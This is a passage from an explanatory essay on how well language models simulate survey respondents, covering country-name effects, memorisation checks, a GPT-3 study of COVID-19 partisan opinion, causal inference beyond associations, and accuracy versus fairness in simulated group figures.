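In the key experiment, Qwen received profiles of real respondents. When the profiles contained only gender, age and year of birth, the correlation between simulated and real national averages was −0.03 for the typical question. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Adding further details, including education, income and politics, did not consistently improve it.

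The first result is evidence against one innocent explanation, that countries differ in the simulation because their people differ in age and sex. Wang also designed a stricter test, which kept each respondent's profile the same but gave the wrong country name. If the mix of people produced the national differences, changing the name should have no effect. Wang concludes that the country's name introduces an assumption that the other facts about a respondent don't change.

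Within countries, the simulated answers had almost no relationship with those of the real people they represented, though the sample was large enough to detect even a very weak one. An average of neighbouring countries' survey results came closer to each country's real figures than the models did in any version of the test, and it ranked the countries about as well as the models did.

The correlation of 0.52 doesn't establish that the assumption is a stereotype. Given the name "Sweden", the model might draw on what Swedes told pollsters or on what other people say about Swedes, and where the two agree, its answers will look the same either way. Telling them apart requires cases where reputation and survey results differ. As evidence that such cases exist, Wang cites research from 2005 in which people largely agreed with one another about national characters, but their ratings did not match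 the measured personalities of the people in those nations.

In the study, the prompt for 39 of the 42 questions gave the answer scale only as digits, such as "0–10", and didn't say what the ends meant. When a scale ran in an unexpected direction, with 1 meaning "very" and 4 meaning "not at all", the model could rank the countries backwards. Naming the ends of the scale in words prevented this. A researcher who finds a reversed association should therefore check that the prompt explains the scale before concluding that the model holds a false belief. Both models were small and dated from 2024, so larger ones may rely less on the country's name or infer the direction of a scale more reliably.

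### Has the model seen the table?

A model may match a survey's main results because they were published and were in its training data. This is not a problem for someone who only wants the published figure. But a researcher who takes the match as a sign that the model will also be right about groups nobody has tabulated needs to know whether the model memorised the figure or inferred it from other knowledge.

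The simplest check is to ask the model whether it can recall the table. When Doudkin tried this, the models declined to reproduce the tables. That is weak evidence that they hadn't learned the data, because a model might be unable to recite a table and still have learned roughly what is in it. If a model did produce a table, that would also be weak evidence of memorization, since a model can make up a convincing version of a table it has never seen.

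Plečko and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 for memorisation less directly. A model that has memorised a question with its answer should put nearly all its probability on one option and score well. They found no relationship between how concentrated the models' probabilities were and how well they scored. This is some evidence that the models had not memorised the benchmark's questions. But the training data could have contained a government table without containing any question about it, and the benchmark's best scores included those for occupations, degrees and arrests, where the exact figures are online.

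A stronger check uses figures that nobody has published. Doudkin returned to the question about life events from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study and calculated the real answers for three narrow groups, each defined by a combination of gender, age, region and education. Doudkin then compared the models with the mean baseline, which here gives every group the published national figures, as a model would if it had memorised only the national table. This baseline was wrong by 7.00 percentage points on average.

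The models did slightly worse than the national table. Two models simulating members of each group had an average error of 7.65 points, even when Doudkin used whichever of two ways of asking gave the better result. Asking directly for the group's figures gave 7.47. Each approach beat the national table in three of six comparisons, so the evidence that the models were worse is weak, but they were no better. A test on the published national figures would not reveal this weakness, because there the national table is the right answer.

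A later analysis covered 30 more groups, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Source of the estimates | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| National figures for every group | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Simulated people selecting events | 11.36 | 12.14 |
| Simulated people giving probabilities | 6.08 | 5.09 |
| Probabilities, corrected using ten known groups | 4.42 | 2.77 |

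The national figures were again more accurate than either model's uncorrected answers. The models' probabilities put the overall frequency of an event too high or too low, but they largely captured which groups experienced it more often. For a typical life event, the correlation between the real and simulated differences across groups was 0.79 for Claude and 0.86 for Gemini. The correction in the last row adds or subtracts one fixed amount per event, so it changes the levels without changing the differences between groups.

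This is better evidence of knowledge about groups than any match with a national table, because a memorised national table contains no group differences. But Doudkin chose groups that differed widely, which makes high correlations easier to get, and planned this analysis only after seeing the first results. The group figures were unpublished, but anyone could calculate them from the survey's public raw data. Doudkin also has a commercial interest in simulated panels, although the main results count against the way sellers usually validate them.

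### Opinions about an event the model had never read about

Memory is easiest to rule out when the event happened after the training text ended. GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 reached the United States. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used GPT-3 to test whether the political split over the pandemic was already implicit in what Americans had written.

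Each prompt began by describing a speaker as either "a strong conservative and a lifelong Republican" or "a strong liberal and a lifelong Democrat", who had voted for their party's candidate in 2016 and thought the other party was a disaster. It then introduced the COVID-19 pandemic as a major political issue, named one of 49 controversies, such as whether masks should be mandatory, and left GPT-3 to complete the speaker's opinion. Variations in wording brought the total to 358 prompts, and the researchers collected 500 completions of each. A second program scored every completion by whether its meaning was closer to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea".

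A prediction counted as correct if the liberal and conservative completions differed in the same direction as liberals and conservatives do in real surveys, and 84% of predictions were correct. The simulated liberals were more willing to be vaccinated and more supportive of mask mandates and lockdowns, while the simulated conservatives preferred to leave these decisions to individuals.

Kozlowski and colleagues compare this result with chance, and in all their tests the probability of doing so well by luck is below 0.001. A more demanding baseline would be the simple rule that liberals favour government action and conservatives oppose it, which would also get many of these questions right. But that rule looks more obvious now than it did in 2019, when there was some reason to expect the opposite. Kozlowski and colleagues cite research linking conservatism to fear of threats and contamination,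 and Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014.

The prompt also included part of the answer, because it described the pandemic as politically controversial. The experiment therefore tests whether GPT-3 could predict which side each party would take, but not whether it could have predicted that the parties would divide. It also measured only the direction of the split, not its size.

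GPT-3 wrongly predicted that conservatives would be more likely than liberals to support requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants, and more likely to say that the virus was something to fear. When the researchers had the model give reasons, its simulated conservatives often described the virus as a foreign weapon, while some of its simulated liberals were unafraid because they trusted the government and scientists to deal with it. These reasons are plausible extensions of what each side believed in 2019, but they support the wrong predictions.

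Even so, this is strong evidence that a model can match survey results without having memorized them. GPT-3's training data contained no polls about COVID-19, yet it usually predicted the direction of the partisan difference correctly. But the political cues it was given were very strong, so the result may not extend to characteristics such as age or education, which divide opinion less.

### From associations to causes

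A correct association isn't enough to predict what would happen if something changed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: seeing ("What share of graduates volunteer?"), doing ("What share of people would volunteer if everyone got a degree?") and imagining ("Would this graduate have volunteered without the degree?"). Surveys, and nearly all comparisons between models and surveys, concern the first level.

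Suppose again that 40% of graduates and 24% of other adults volunteer. In one possible world, studying makes people more likely to volunteer, and a degree raises anyone's chance from 24% to 40%. In another, only upbringing matters: 48% of people whose parents volunteered do so themselves, compared with 16% of everyone else, whether or not they have a degree. If 75% of graduates and 25% of non-graduates had parents who volunteered, the shares are

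graduates: 0.75 × 48% + 0.25 × 16% = 40%

non-graduates: 0.25 × 48% + 0.75 × 16% = 24%

A survey of education and volunteering would give the same results in both worlds, but sending more people to university would increase volunteering only in the first. A model could match that survey exactly and still be wrong about the effect of a degree.

This is an instance of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022. It holds that data from the first level don't settle questions at the second or third without further assumptions about causes. Plečko and colleagues add that if a model's distribution differs from the true one, its conclusions about interventions aren't guaranteed to be valid, even if its assumptions about causes are correct. The models they tested had inaccurate distributions, so they are sceptical of using such models for causal questions.

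The scepticism is reasonable, but "no guarantee" doesn't mean "wrong". The earlier example of Simpson's paradox shows why. At either age, a medical condition was 5 points less common among graduates, but it was 19 points more common among graduates overall because they were older. Suppose age is the only thing that affects both education and the condition. The share of people who would have the condition if everyone had education x is then

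P(Y | do(x)) = Σ P(Y | x, age) P(age)

where "do" marks an intervention and the sum runs over the ages. The formula weights each age by its share of the whole population instead of its share of graduates. With half the population old, it gives 35% if everyone had a degree and 40% if nobody did, so a degree lowers the rate by 5 points.

The model that swapped the ages of the two groups got the sign of the overall difference wrong. But its figures at each age were right, and so was its figure for the share of the whole population that is old, so the formula gives exactly the right effect. Other errors in the distribution would make the answer wrong, so the match matters only for the figures that the calculation uses. Taken literally, the lack of a guarantee would also apply to every survey, since no survey matches the population perfectly.

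A model can also learn about interventions directly, because its training text includes reports of experiments. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 predicted most of the variation in average effects across 70 American survey experiments. This suggests that a model can know something about causes even if it knows population shares poorly. It doesn't show that models are reliable about causes in general. GPT-4o mini, for example, wrongly predicted that raising the price of groceries would at first make people more willing to buy them.

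The safest approach is to base the result on something other than the model, such as a randomised experiment. Because chance decides who receives the treatment, the comparison between the groups is valid even if the model's predictions are wrong. Researchers can still use the model to choose which experiments to run.

### Accuracy and fairness

Whether a mismatch is a fault depends partly on how someone will use the figure. Anthis and colleagues give two examples. In 2024, 90% of executives at the 500 largest US companies were men. If a researcher simulates executives to study leadership, a model whose developers tried hard to prevent stereotyping may make half of them women, which would make the simulation less accurate. US pharmacists used to be mostly men, but 60% are now women, so a model that portrays them mainly as men repeats an outdated stereotype, and correcting it would make the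 simulation more accurate.

Reducing bias can therefore make a model more or less accurate, and Anthis and colleagues recommend that studies report which happened. They also distinguish between what a group believes and whether it is true. If English people have a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of English people should include the mistake.

An accurate figure can still do harm when someone applies it to an individual. The 90% figure describes who holds executive jobs now, not how well a particular woman would do in one. A recruitment program that marked her down because of it would be treating past appointments as evidence about her ability. Using even a relevant group figure can be unfair to individuals. If 40% of applicants from one group and 30% from another would succeed in a job, an employer who hired only from the first group would turn away every capable applicant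 from the second.

Hiding real differences also does harm. Diabetes is much more common among older people, and a chatbot that gave everyone the same probability to treat all groups alike would falsely reassure many of the people at greatest risk. A user who asks about people like herself needs the accurate figure for her group.

Other uses don't require a particular figure. A teacher who requests ten stories about company directors may want five of the directors to be women, and nobody needs to read the stories as a claim about the labour market. But an auditor could misjudge whether the balance is deliberate or the model has the wrong figure. To check, the auditor can ask the same model what share of real executives are men. If the answer is about 90% and the stories are still balanced, the model has the right figure and its stories follow a different standard. An answer of 50% would misinform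 anyone who asked the question.
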